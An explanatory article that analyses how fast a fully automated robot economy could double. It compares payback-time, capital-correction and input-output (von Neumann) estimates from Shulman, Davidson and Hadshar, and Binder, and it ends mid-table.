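# How fast robots could double: payback times, energy payback and the growth rates of organisms

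## What a robot doubling time is and what has been claimed

The robot doubling time is the time it takes for the number of robots in use to double. Demographers use the same measure for populations, and economists use it for national output. For robots, it has become the usual measure in arguments about how fast factories, mines and power plants could expand if machines did all the work in them, including building more machines.

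World economic output now doubles about every 15 years, by the reckoning of the host in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a long interview of June 2024. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do.) The world's robots took six years over their latest doubling, as Davidson and Hadshar report in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note for the organisation Forethought. Several writers think full automation would cut this to about a year, later to months, and at the physical limit to weeks or days. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill take up the case for weekly doubling in a podcast, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

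These figures imply very different amounts of growth because doubling compounds. A stock that doubles every three years grows tenfold in a decade, and one that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold. Monthly doubling multiplies the stock by 4,096 in a year. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher and the guest in the 2024 interview, uses that last number to argue that a country with a one-year lead could have robots on the Moon and all the asteroids before its rivals caught up.

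### Doubling time, production, build time and payback

If the stock of robots grows at a steady continuous rate g, after t years it is e^(gt) times its starting size. It doubles when e^(gt) = 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.693/g. The stock doubles every year at a rate of 0.693 per year, every 8.3 months at a rate of 1, and every 4.2 months at a rate of 2. The recent six-year doubling of the robot stock corresponds to a rate of about 0.12 per year.

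Yearly production is a different quantity from doubling time. Shulman estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023 that the world's car industry could make a billion human-sized robots a year if it switched to producing them. At a constant billion a year, starting from almost none, the stock reaches one billion after a year, two billion after two, four billion after four and eight billion after eight, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The doubling time stays constant only if production grows in proportion to the stock, which means the robot factories must double too. Doubling production also doesn't necessarily double the stock. If a million robots are in use and output rises from 50,000 to 100,000 a year, a year's production at the higher rate adds only a tenth to the stock.

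The time to build one robot is an even poorer guide to doubling time. If a plant takes two days to assemble each robot and finishes a thousand a day, it needs a thousand days to double a stock of a million. Cutting assembly to one day brings the first robot out sooner, but the doubling time falls only if the plant also finishes more robots per day.

Writers most often derive a doubling time from payback time, the time a machine takes to produce value equal to its own price. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker and pays for itself in six weeks. The owner then has $30,000, but that buys a second robot only if someone can still build one at the old price while every other owner is ordering too.

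### From payback to doubling

Grant for the moment that the money does become robots. Let P be the payback time in years and N the number of robots. Each robot yields 1/P of a robot's price per year, and the owners spend all of it on new robots as it comes in:

dN/dt = N/P

If the payback time is P, the stock of robots grows exponentially at the rate g = 1/P and doubles in 0.693P. A payback time of six months gives a doubling time of a little over four months.

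The doubling time is shorter than the payback time because a fleet can pool its income. A thousand robots with a six-month payback together earn the price of another robot about every four and a half hours, and each new robot starts earning at once. If each robot instead has a separate owner who must save the full price before buying another, the fleet stays the same size for six months and then doubles, so the doubling time is P. Davidson and Hadshar use this simpler version. Their hypothetical robot costs $100,000 and produces $240,000 of value a year, which gives a doubling time of five months; continuous reinvestment would give three and a half. (Their summary table inverts the ratio, showing wage over cost, but their worked example is correct.) Using 0.69P instead of P shortens the doubling time by at most 31 percent, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

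Two refinements matter more, the share s of the yield that owners reinvest and the rate d at which robots wear out, which make growth g = s/P − d. Without wear, reinvesting half the yield doubles the doubling time. Wear has little effect when payback is quick, but a large one when it is slow. If a fifth of the robots wear out each year, the doubling time rises from 4.2 to 4.6 months with a six-month payback, and from under three years to about fourteen with a four-year payback.

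The main weakness of these calculations is that they treat robots as the only thing needed to make robots. Today's price for a robot includes only a small fraction of the cost of the plant that built it, because the plant will go on building robots for years. A fleet that doubles in a year needs a second plant within that year, along with more machine tools, mines and generating capacity. When Shulman gave a robot payback time of "some months" in 2023, his interviewer Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that this was a financial return. Shulman agreed and said that the financial and physical returns would diverge.

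A robot's payback time can be much shorter than the doubling time, as an invented example shows. Suppose a $30,000 robot can multiply only together with $270,000 of factory, tools and power supply, and the whole package earns no more than the robot's wage. Counting the whole package raises the payback time from six weeks to sixty and the doubling time from four weeks to about 42. Binder can therefore give a six-week payback and a one-year doubling time in the same article without contradiction. In his input-output calculation, which traces what every industry buys from every other, robots and computer chips are a small fraction of what the economy has to reproduce, so making them ten times more expensive barely changes the result.

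### Full automation and capital goods

Capital goods are durable things that people use to produce other things. A baker's oven is a capital good, but a loaf of bread is not, because it is soon eaten. Factories, lorries, power plants and robots are also capital goods.

Full automation means that machines can do every task needed to make more machines, with no human labour. Current technology is far from that. A household washing machine does the washing, but people load and repair it, and people mined the ore, ran the press that shaped the drum and drove the delivery van. Under full automation, machines would do all of those jobs. Davidson and Hadshar picture an array of machines in many factories, each making parts for others, which together can reproduce the whole array, so no single robot has to be able to copy itself.

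The argument for faster growth is that the supply of workers currently limits it. A second oven is worth little to a bakery with only one baker, and a tenth is worth nothing. Shulman makes the same point about industry at large, where extra factories lose value as the number of workers per factory falls. The human population grows by only about 1 percent a year, so the workforce limits growth however much steel and concrete a country can produce. As Binder puts it, "you cannot manufacture new workers". He notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital goods. If factories could make robots that did the workers' jobs, investment would no longer be limited by the supply of people. Output could be reinvested in capacity to produce more output, and growth would compound as fast as the machinery could copy itself.

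Shulman gives evidence that doubling every input, including workers, roughly doubles output. Japan has few natural resources per head and many times Singapore's population, and its economy is much larger because more workers with more equipment can repeat what already works. Doubling computing power alone has had a smaller effect. He estimates that each doubling of the world's computing power has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling, because computers did only a small part of the work and the other inputs did not grow as fast.

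The result therefore depends heavily on automation being full. Binder replies that a few leftover human tasks would slow growth less than one might expect. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. That is a large expansion, but it is only a little over four doublings, or about four years' growth at the pace he calculates. It also requires that displaced office staff and drivers can all do the remaining work. He expects that by the time labour runs short again, people will have found a way to automate the remainder.

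### The claims and their conditions

Most estimates of the initial doubling time, assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it, range from months to a few years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a figure of months, based on a payback calculation like the one above for a robot costing about $100,000. This assumes that the time to build factories is not a bottleneck. Davidson and Hadshar include the time to build factories. Their main text puts the first doublings "on the order of a year", but the supporting appendix concludes that "a few years" is likely. Both methods in the appendix give about a year or less, and its closing paragraphs add that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years. Davidson and Hadshar don't explain why their estimate changes, so it is better to quote both figures.

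Binder's one-year figure is based on the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy with given production methods can grow if it reinvests all its output. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) calculates this rate for the production methods of American industry in 2017. The rate reflects the technology available at the start, but it is not a forecast for the first year, because present-day economies make too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow that fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* distinguishes the long-run rate from the time to the first doubling of total output, which Binder puts at several years.

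Shulman's 2023 estimate is harder to classify because it mixes existing machines with expected improvements. He starts with human workers directed by AI and a converted car industry, and arrives at a robot doubling time of less than a year, then of months. He allows that building whole factories for a single year's growth could raise capital costs tenfold, but expects larger scale, better design and the removal of wages to cut costs tenfold or more. His result depends on these two effects roughly cancelling, which he judges to be the case without a calculation.

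In the 2024 interview, Shulman gives a payback time for robots of "well under a year". His one-month doubling is for energy supply, and only after solar technology has improved by about another factor of ten. It was the host, Rob Wiblin, who spoke of the economy doubling "every couple of months", as a summary. Shulman did not object, and he later contrasted doubling every year with doubling every month, using the monthly pace to represent the maximum speed.

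Binder also arrives at a doubling time of months, but by a different method. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, he considers what would happen if industry chose its methods again for a world of nearly free labour, using only techniques that exist now or have existed at some time since 1947. His central range is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

The doubling times of days and weeks come from biology. Davidson and Hadshar use fruit flies and rats as evidence of how fast a complicated self-copying thing can multiply, and offer the result as a limit on what technology could ever reach. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses fruit flies and duckweed in a similar way, and adds that flies don't need planning approval. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Shulman mentions sun-powered bacteria that can double in a day under ideal conditions.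 He takes them as proof that such a pace is possible but not as a limit, and bets that technology can go beyond biology in some important ways.

In the table, "upper bound" means a bound on speed, and so the shortest doubling time that the writer thinks possible.

| Source | Figure | Conditions | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman, Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2023 | Under a year | AI directs people and robots; car industry converts; cost savings offset the price of new factories | Starting speed |
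| Same interview | Months | Larger scale, no wage bill, ordinary technical progress | Speed with better methods |
| Shulman, 80,000 Hours, June 2024 | One month, for energy supply only | Solar technology improves about tenfold again | Speed with better methods |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025 | Months | Robots at about $100,000 pay for more robots; factory building causes no delay | Starting speed |
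| Davidson and Hadshar, May 2025, main text | Order of a year | Current physical technology, abundant AI labour | Starting speed |
| Same note, end of appendix | A few years | Full automation arrives in the real world, with existing industry to draw on | Starting speed |
| Same note | Days or weeks | Technology reaches the pace of fruit flies or rats | Upper bound |
| Binder, August 2026 | About a year; well under two with construction delays | Full automation, 2017 US methods, all output reinvested, industry already rebuilt for growth | Starting speed |
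| Same article | 20 months | As above, with half of output reinvested | Starting speed |
| Binder, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, 2026 | Four to eight months | Best existing or historical methods, all output reinvested | Speed with better methods |

The rows count different things. Davidson and Hadshar count robots and other machines that do physical work, Binder counts the physical output of a whole economy, and Shulman variously counts robots, energy and industry as a whole. Over a long stretch of steady growth, these would all have the same doubling time, but in the early years they would differ because robots start from a small base and power stations from a large one.

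The sources that agree on roughly a year share ideas and data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt with the idea of measuring how fast physical capital makes more of itself, and they give the result more weight than their robot payback estimate. Binder builds on Arnscheidt's earlier work and thanks Davidson for comments. Both calculations use data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, so an error in how that data values factories and machinery could shift both estimates in the same direction.

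## How long a robot takes to earn its own price

Davidson and Hadshar calculate a robot's payback time for an imaginary case in which humanoid robots suddenly become available tomorrow, able to do any physical job as well as a person and with unlimited AI to direct them. American manual labourers earn about $40,000 a year. The robots work day and night, which triples that figure, and they match very productive workers, which doubles it to $240,000. Humanoids currently cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to produce. At the $100,000 used in the calculation, a robot pays for itself in five months.

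Binder's six-week figure uses a higher wage and leaves out the productivity bonus. At $30 an hour, 8,760 hours a year, his robot's work is worth $262,800 a year. The robot's $30,000 price is roughly what he expects once factories make robots in the same numbers as cars today.

These two robots earn nearly the same amount per year, so their payback times of six weeks and five months differ almost entirely because of their prices. Shulman's estimates are rougher. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he started with a factory worker's pay of $50,000 a year, supposed that a first-rate worker who never stopped would produce "a few hundred thousand dollars" of value, and compared that with the price of a $50,000 robot. If the value is $300,000 a year, the payback time is two months. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he used a price of $50,000 to $100,000 and assumed that each robot would replace several factory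 workers.

The table shows how far the answer moves when the inputs change.

| Case | Robot price | Work per year | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | $100,000 | $240,000 | 5 months |
| Their robot at the bottom of the price range | $30,000 | $240,000 | 6.5 weeks |
| Their robot at the top of the price range | $150,000 | $240,000 | 7.5 months |
| Their robot with average productivity | $100,000 | $120,000 | 10 months |
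| Their robot working one shift a day | $100,000 | $80,000 | 15 months |
| Their robot with one shift and average productivity | $100,000 | $40,000 | 30 months |
| Their robot replacing workers on $10,000 a year | $100,000 | $60,000 | 20 months |
| Binder | $30,000 | $262,800 | 6 weeks |
| Binder's robot at $100,000 | $100,000 | $262,800 | 4.6 months |

The $10,000 wage is Shulman's rough figure for mean income worldwide. A payback of a few months depends on American wages, and the same machine would take much longer to earn back its price in most of the world.

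(The summary table in which Davidson and Hadshar print this doubling-time formula upside down also inverts the one for their other method, dividing a factory's yearly value added by the value of its equipment.)

The factor of two for productivity is reasonable if the robot matches the best people. Davidson and Hadshar also cite studies showing that the very best workers within a single firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. A factor of two is too high for jobs where a machine sets the pace, since an expert lorry driver doesn't cover twice the distance of an average one.

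Round-the-clock work is a bigger assumption. A robot can work the night shift only if the plant around it also runs at night, and the extra hours wear it out sooner. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020), a set of nine interviews with robot makers, manufacturers and research institutes, reports that makers of industrial arms typically aim for about 16,000 hours of operation, though some products last 80,000. Nobody has comparable records for humanoids at work. A robot running all 8,760 hours of the year would reach 16,000 hours in less than two years. With that rate of wear included in the growth formula, the five-month robot's doubling time under continuous reinvestment rises from 3.5 months to 4.5.

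Many robot arms probably last longer than the 16,000-hour target. *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005), a press release from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, put the average service life at 12 to 15 years. A robot that ran for 16,000 hours over that period would average only 20 to 26 hours a week.

### What robots have earned in practice

Robots already at work have taken longer to pay for themselves. *Industrial robot costs*, a collection of more than 20 case studies by the research consultancy Thunder Said Energy, gives an average payback time of 1.5 years. The average robot in the collection costs $130,000 to install and replaces 1.3 full-time jobs. The cases are selected, and companies are more likely to publicise installations that paid off, so the typical payback time may well be longer.

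The cost per job replaced explains most of the difference. In the case studies, replacing one job costs about $100,000. The robot in Davidson and Hadshar does the work of six people for $100,000, or about $17,000 per job. Binder's robot covers the hours of more than four full-time workers for $30,000, or under $7,000 per job.

Much of the real cost is integration, which means designing the cell around the robot, making grippers and fixtures, programming the robot and adjusting everything until the production line runs. One robot maker interviewed for *The State of Industrial Robotics* put the cost of integration at four to five times that of the robot. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* (2024) repeats the range from earlier work, so it may not be a second measurement. It adds that integration can take several months, and describes a project where the engineers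 had to change their design because the site had changed and a pole now stood in the robot's path.

If the average installation in the case studies costs $130,000, and that is five or six times the price of the arm, then the arm costs $22,000 to $26,000 and integration a little over $100,000. On this evidence, it makes more sense to add about $100,000 to the price of a $100,000 humanoid than to multiply the price by five or six. Adding $100,000 per robot raises the payback time from five months to ten in Davidson and Hadshar's case, and from six weeks to six months in Binder's. The increase is proportionally larger in Binder's case because the robot is cheaper.

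Full automation would reduce the programming part of that expense more easily than the physical part. Binder points out that industrial arms have long been strong and precise enough, but because they could neither see nor think, engineers had to program every motion in advance at great cost. Capable AI would do that programming cheaply, and a general-purpose robot that could walk up to an existing workstation would need less of it. But one manufacturer in *The State of Industrial Robotics* said that a new object on the line often means redesigning the whole cell around the gripper. Another doubted that easier programming alone would shorten integration in industries like carmaking, which need very reliable equipment. Manufacturers also told the interviewers that when a line closes they often throw its robots away, because fitting them into a new line costs more than buying new ones.

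The record also shows that quick payback doesn't by itself produce quick doubling. If owners of robots with a 1.5-year payback put all the earnings into more robots, the stock would double in about a year, but its latest doubling took six years. The International Federation of Robotics (2025) counted 542,000 industrial robots installed in 2024, slightly more than twice the number installed in 2014. Thunder Said Energy thinks the main limit is what robots can do. A company that has automated its welding can't spend the savings on robots for jobs no robot can do yet. Full automation would remove that limit by definition, so the slow record is weak evidence against fast growth afterwards.

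### When robot labour becomes cheap

The $240,000 a year is what the robot's work would sell for while people still do nearly all such work. A large supply of robots would push that price down. If it fell by 90%, to $24,000, and the robot still cost $100,000, the payback time would rise from five months to more than four years, even though the robot tightened just as many bolts a day.

The robot's price would fall too, since labour goes into making it. If labour makes up half the price and the other half stays the same, the robot now costs $55,000 and pays for itself in 2.3 years. If labour were the whole price, the robot would cost $10,000 and the payback time would still be five months. Payback lengthens when wages fall because robots also require steel, electronics and factory time, whose costs fall less than wages do.

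Payback times don't directly measure how fast robots can make more robots, which depends on the hours of robot work, tonnes of metal and machine time needed to build each one. If robot work sells for less only because it has become plentiful, payback takes longer, but those requirements haven't changed and the physical doubling time need not change either. A forecaster who watched payback times alone would then wrongly report a slowdown.

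Wages can also fall because there are too many robots for the available equipment. If a thousand robots are sent to a building site with ten excavators, most of them will be idle. The extra robots earn little because they add little output, so the longer payback time correctly reflects the shortage of equipment. The two cases look the same in money figures. Binder therefore measures growth in physical output and doesn't convert it to GDP, because the prices used for the conversion would also collapse.

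Early on, prices could move the other way. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, making physical goods more expensive for a while and drawing more people into factory work. A robot's work would then be worth more than today's wage, but the robot would also cost more, and we can't tell from the calculation which effect would be larger.

### Paying for the next factory

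The other input is the price of the robot, which rises with fast growth because owners have to pay for factories sooner. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion, lasts ten years and makes 10,000 robots a year. Spreading the cost over the plant's life adds $10,000 to the price of each robot. If the owners want to double production within a year, they need a second plant that year, and they have to cover its cost from the sale of this year's 10,000 robots, at $100,000 per robot.

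Davidson and Hadshar turn this into a correction. They multiply the part of the robot's cost that pays for factories and equipment by the amortisation period divided by the doubling time. With a ten-year period and a one-year doubling time, that part of the cost rises tenfold. They give no estimate of how large the part is, so call it c, a share of the robot's price between 0 and 1. With money in thousands of dollars and the doubling time T in years, their robot must satisfy

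240T = 100(1 − c) + 100c(10/T)

The left side is what one robot earns during a doubling. The right side is what another robot costs, with labour and materials at the usual price and capital goods at the raised one. T appears on both sides because hurrying makes the next robot more expensive. Solving the equation, and the same equation with Binder's price and earnings, gives these doubling times:

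| Capital share of the robot's price | $100,000 robot earning $240,000 a year | $30,000 robot earning $262,800 a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 years | 0.11 years |
| 20 percent | 1.1 years | 0.53 years |
| 50 percent | 1.55 years | 0.78 years |
| 100 percent | 2.0 years | 1.07 years |

These figures assume, as Davidson and Hadshar do, that owners save up the full price before buying. If owners reinvested continuously, the figures in the top row would fall by 31 percent but the rest by only 17 to 19 percent, because doubling faster also raises the capital cost of each robot.

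Davidson and Hadshar check whether a two-year doubling would be affordable rather than solving the equation. They reason that a robot earns six times as much in two years as in five months, while the amortised costs are only five times higher. But two years is 4.8 times five months, so earnings and costs roughly match, and only if the whole price is capital cost. Two years is therefore at the slow end of the doubling times their correction implies.

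The right value of c is unclear. A robot company's own plant may be a modest part of its costs, but it also buys motors, chips and steel, whose prices include the cost of the suppliers' plants, all the way back to mining. For capital goods in general, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that human labour is very roughly half the cost. If robots are similar, c is at most about a half, and the $100,000 robot doubles in around a year and a half or less.

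A low price shortens the doubling time less than the simple payback calculation implies. Binder's robot has a payback time less than a third as long as Davidson and Hadshar's, but after the correction its doubling time is about half as long. When capital costs dominate, the doubling time varies with the square root of the payback time, so cutting the price of robots to a quarter only halves the doubling time.

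For the same reason, Davidson and Hadshar overstate what AI would save. They argue that if half the cost of a robot is now human cognitive labour, removing it would halve the doubling time. That holds for the uncorrected calculation. But for the robot whose price is half labour and half capital, removing all the labour cuts the doubling time from 1.55 years to 1.44, because the factories were the main expense and still have to be paid for. If AI also halves the cost of building the factories, the doubling time drops to about one year. Their final figure for this method, about a year or less, therefore requires either cheaper factories as well as cheaper robots, or a small capital share.

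The doubling time also depends on the ten-year period. Shulman mentioned ten years for a factory but five for some of its equipment. If the period is five years throughout, the half-capital robot doubles in 1.1 years instead of 1.55.

Even the corrected figures omit the extra cost of building a factory in a hurry. They also include only the capital used to make robots, not the tools and power supply that the robots need for their work.

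### What a short payback time is good evidence for

The shorter a robot's payback time, the more a buyer could afford to pay for it. Someone content to recover the money within a year could pay almost nine times the price of Binder's robot, or 2.4 times the price of the one in Davidson and Hadshar. The extra money could pay for factories whose builders recover their costs over one year instead of ten, for overtime, or for outbidding other users of the same machine tools.

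In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman made this argument about computer chips, where the margin is much wider than for robots, particularly robots at $100,000 each. An AI chip cost about $30,000 and, by his estimate, did roughly as much computation as a human brain. If it did work worth $100 an hour, it would repay its price in 300 hours, or under two weeks. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading chips, had revenue of around $70 billion in 2022 and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. If it had to recover the entire value of that plant and equipment from one year's customers, on top of what they already paid, its prices would rise to about 2.4 times their former level. A chip that rose in the same proportion would cost about $73,000 and still pay for itself in a month. Shulman concluded that the industry could afford what would otherwise be "profligate waste"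 in building production facilities.

The other point in favour of the simple calculation is that robot makers can start by converting existing factories, such as car plants, instead of building new ones. Davidson and Hadshar note that new factories are needed only once demand for robots exceeds what the world's existing industrial capital could produce. Until then, production can grow by shifting more of that capital to robots, so the correction for new factories doesn't apply in full.

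Five months, or even six weeks, could be a fair estimate of the payback time for an early buyer, when robots are few, wages are still high and there are factories left to convert. Those conditions disappear as robots multiply. Even at the start, one buyer's return is a poor guide to how fast the whole stock of robots will grow. Binder expects heavy investment in robots, but still expects the economy's total output to take several years to double, partly because the machine tools needed to build robots are in short supply.

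## How fast the whole stock of capital can reproduce itself

Factories, machine tools and power plants have to multiply along with the robots, so another way to estimate the doubling time is to calculate how long all that equipment together takes to produce its own value. Davidson and Hadshar do this for American manufacturing, which in 2022 had value added (sales minus purchases from other businesses) of $2.6 trillion and physical capital worth $5.4 trillion. Their note prints both figures in billions, but this must be a slip, because Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts all private plant and equipment in the US at about $27 trillion. With value added of $2.6 trillion a year, manufacturing produces the value of its own capital in 2.1 years. With continuous reinvestment, the capital would double in 1.4 years.

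American manufacturing employs roughly 13 million people and has a little over $400,000 of plant and equipment per worker. That is four times the price of Davidson and Hadshar's robot and about fourteen times the price of Binder's. The gap is probably wider, because workers on different shifts share equipment, and a robot working day and night would need more than one worker's share. A cheaper robot therefore saves only a small part of the cost of expanding a factory.

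Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but they give this little weight because very determined companies have finished ambitious ones sooner. The ratio also ignores the cost of human labour, but they expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh it. Finally, they divide the doubling time by two to four to allow for better management by AI. Doubling each worker's productivity and tripling each firm's would give a factor of six, but they use a lower one because new factories are hard to build quickly. They arrive at a doubling time of about a year or less.

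The division by two to four causes the entire drop from two years to one, and the evidence for it is weak. The tripling compares average firms with firms two standard deviations better. But a firm can look productive because it charges high prices or has a good location, and AI can't give every firm those advantages. In Part 3 of his series, Binder attributes only about a third of the gap between good and average plants to things AI could fix, and credits AI with a gain of roughly a tenth. The doubling time stays close to two years if his figure replaces theirs.

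The ratio has other weaknesses. The $2.6 trillion includes goods such as breakfast cereal and medicines, which aren't used to build machines. The $5.4 trillion leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories and would have to grow with them. Some output also has to replace what wears out. If a tenth of manufacturing's capital wore out each year, the growth rate under continuous reinvestment would fall from 0.48 to 0.38, and the doubling time would rise from 1.4 years to 1.8. Correcting for all this requires a record of which industries supply which others.

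### Input-output tables and a two-good economy

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to study those links. Each industry's column lists its inputs, like a recipe. The column for aluminium smelting might list electricity, ore and machining. As Binder recounts, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest steady growth that a set of recipes allows.

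An invented economy with only two goods shows how the calculation works. In it, nothing wears out, materials are free, and robots do all the work. The table gives the equipment needed to maintain a given output.

| Output | Machines in use | Robots in use |
|---|---|---|
| One machine a year | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| One robot a year | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Suppose the economy has 100 machines and 48 robots. If 87 of the machines and 44 of the robots make machines, they produce 87 new machines a year. The other 13 machines and 4 robots produce about 42 new robots a year. Both stocks then grow at the same rate, about 0.87 a year, and double every 9.5 months as long as the owners reinvest everything.

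In general, let x be the list of yearly outputs and B the matrix of equipment requirements. Producing x takes a stock of Bx. If everything grows at the same rate g, each year's output is g times the stock:

x = gBx, or Bx = (1/g)x

So 1/g is an eigenvalue of B, a number by which the matrix scales a particular mix of goods without changing its proportions. The largest eigenvalue is 1.144, and only its mix contains positive amounts of both goods. The growth rate is therefore 1/1.144, or 0.874 a year.

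Changing the recipes one at a time gives very different results.

| Change to the recipes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 months |
| Robots take a tenth as much equipment to make | 8.4 months |
| Robots take ten times as much equipment to make | 18.5 months |
| Machines take half as many machines to make | 6.1 months |
| Robots copy themselves with no machines at all | 25 days |

The last row shows the kind of figure you get by considering robots alone. Once robots also need machines, cutting the cost of robots to a tenth shortens the doubling time by only about a month, because machines still have to make machines. A tenfold increase in the cost of robots nearly doubles the doubling time. Robots start out as a small part of the total cost, so even a large cut in their cost saves little, but a large increase can add a lot.

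The growth rate also depends on the proportions of the goods. An economy with 100 robots and 10 machines can put only five robots to work making machines, so 95 stand idle. Even if every machine makes more machines, it takes about three years to have enough for all the robots. Binder's several-year delay before total output first doubles comes from a similar shortage of machine tools.

Real recipes also include materials that production uses up and equipment that wears out. If A is the matrix of materials and D the matrix of replacements, output has to cover both before anything is left for growth:

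x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The fastest growth rate is then 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of (I − A − D)⁻¹B, where I is the identity matrix. This is the von Neumann growth rate that Binder calculates.

### Binder's calculation for American industry

Part 1 of the series applies this method to 398 American industries. It takes the recipes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis's 2017 tables and the equipment figures from the bureau's records of fixed assets. Those records divide the economy into only about 70 broad industries, so Binder assigns each of the 398 the same capital per dollar of output as the broad industry it belongs to. He adds about $7 trillion of roads, waterworks and public power plants, which private firms use but don't own.

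Binder adds robots and computing as two more industries. No official table lists the inputs for humanoid robots, so Binder assumes a mix of 40 percent machinery, 30 percent electronics, 20 percent motor vehicles and 10 percent electrical equipment, and assumes that robot makers need the same plant as a car factory. One $30,000 robot body replaces the physical labour of about four full-time manual workers. Replacing any worker, manual or not, also requires a computer to do the thinking. One server with eight AI chips does this for about 130 people and costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre.

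The figure of 130 depends on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of how much computation would match a human brain. His plausible range spans a factor of 10,000, so the cost of computing is far less certain than the price of the robot body.

The growth rate also depends on how intensively manufacturers run their plants. Binder considers four cases, using a Census Bureau survey in which manufacturers report how much they could produce under different conditions.

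| How plants operate | Growth rate if labour is free | With robots and computing | With both at ten times the cost | Doubling time, last two cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 and 2.1 years |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.97 and 1.7 years |
| Around the clock, with normal stoppages | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 and 1.5 years |
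| All 168 hours of the week, with no stoppages | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 and 1.0 years |

Binder's central figure is a growth rate of 0.788 a year, or a doubling time of ten and a half months, for plants that run around the clock but still stop for maintenance and tool changes. He expects a robot economy to grow somewhat faster, since robots could change tools faster than people do. The no-stoppage case is a theoretical limit, because furnaces and cutting tools would still need attention.

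Heavier use might also wear equipment out sooner, but this would lower the growth rate only a little. The official data are calculated on the assumption that a machine loses the same share of its value each year however hard it works. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would be about 0.025 lower in the around-the-clock case and 0.09 lower in the no-stoppage case.

In Binder's table, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time from ten and a half months to eighteen, although his article states that such an increase would not affect the growth rate significantly. The time the whole system takes to produce its own value, which is one divided by the growth rate, is about 1.18 years with free labour. Robots and computing add about five weeks to this at their expected cost and about a year at ten times that cost.

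The uncertainty in Carlsmith's estimate also extends beyond a tenfold increase. Binder, replying to comments as djbinder, his forum name, granted that computing costs a thousand times higher could be "a strong drag on economic growth". He doubted that this would last long, because the cost of running AI at any given level of ability has been falling quickly.

In an economy growing at the central rate, machinery would rise from today's 1.1 percent of output to 17 percent, construction from under 5 percent to almost 20, and primary metals from 0.6 percent to nearly 7. Robots would make up 1.4 percent of output and data centres half a percent. Binder warns that relative prices would change, so the shares are only a rough guide, but they show that much of the growth would consist of machines and buildings used to make more machines and buildings.

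Other rich countries give similar results. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 OECD members, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Without Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he distrusts, their growth rates average 0.54 a year, or a doubling in 1.3 years. They range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The rate for the United States is 0.54 with these tables and 0.61 with the more detailed ones, so combining industries seems to lower the estimate a little.

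This check makes it unlikely that a quirk of American accounting produced the result. It is weaker evidence about industry worldwide, because China, the largest manufacturer, isn't among the 18 countries.

### How much of the output owners reinvest

All of these rates hold only if owners reinvest everything. The 20-month doubling time in Binder's article comes from reinvesting only half of what is left after replacing worn-out equipment. At his central rate, reinvesting a fifth would lengthen the doubling time to more than four years.

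To estimate the share, Part 1 uses a standard model from the economist Frank Ramsey, in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. The best growth rate in this model is

g = (r − ρ)/η

where r is the von Neumann rate, ρ is how heavily the planner discounts the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. If ρ is small, the planner reinvests a share 1/η. Estimates of η run from about 1, which means reinvesting everything, to 2, which means reinvesting half. Binder cites a survey of more than 200 economists whose average answer was 1.35. That would mean reinvesting about three-quarters, for a doubling time of 14 months.

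A higher discount rate could also slow doubling. A planner who saw a 10 percent chance each year of losing everything would set ρ at about 0.1, which would lengthen the doubling time to 16 months. Binder's own example of partial reinvestment, with allowances for construction lags and costlier mining and energy as well, gives a doubling time of about 2.2 years for plants running around the clock.

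These estimates of η come from economies where capital earns a few percent a year. Nobody has seen how a whole society saves when capital can double within a year, and owners might decide they are already rich enough and reinvest less. Binder argues that competition would keep reinvestment high. If two countries start out equal with a von Neumann rate of 0.8, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has more than twice the capacity of the second after two years. This is a good reason to expect heavy reinvestment among rivals, but a weaker one where a single owner or a binding agreement controls most of the machines.

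### Choosing production methods again

The central rate uses American production recipes from 2017. Companies chose those recipes when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap, so they bought durable, labour-saving machines. In a robot economy, labour would be cheap and machines scarce. Part 3 of Binder's series therefore lets industries choose new recipes, and it estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

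He starts from 0.68 a year, the rate for 2017 recipes after allowing for the shortest demonstrated construction times, and then makes several changes.

| Change | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 recipes | 0.68 | 12 months |
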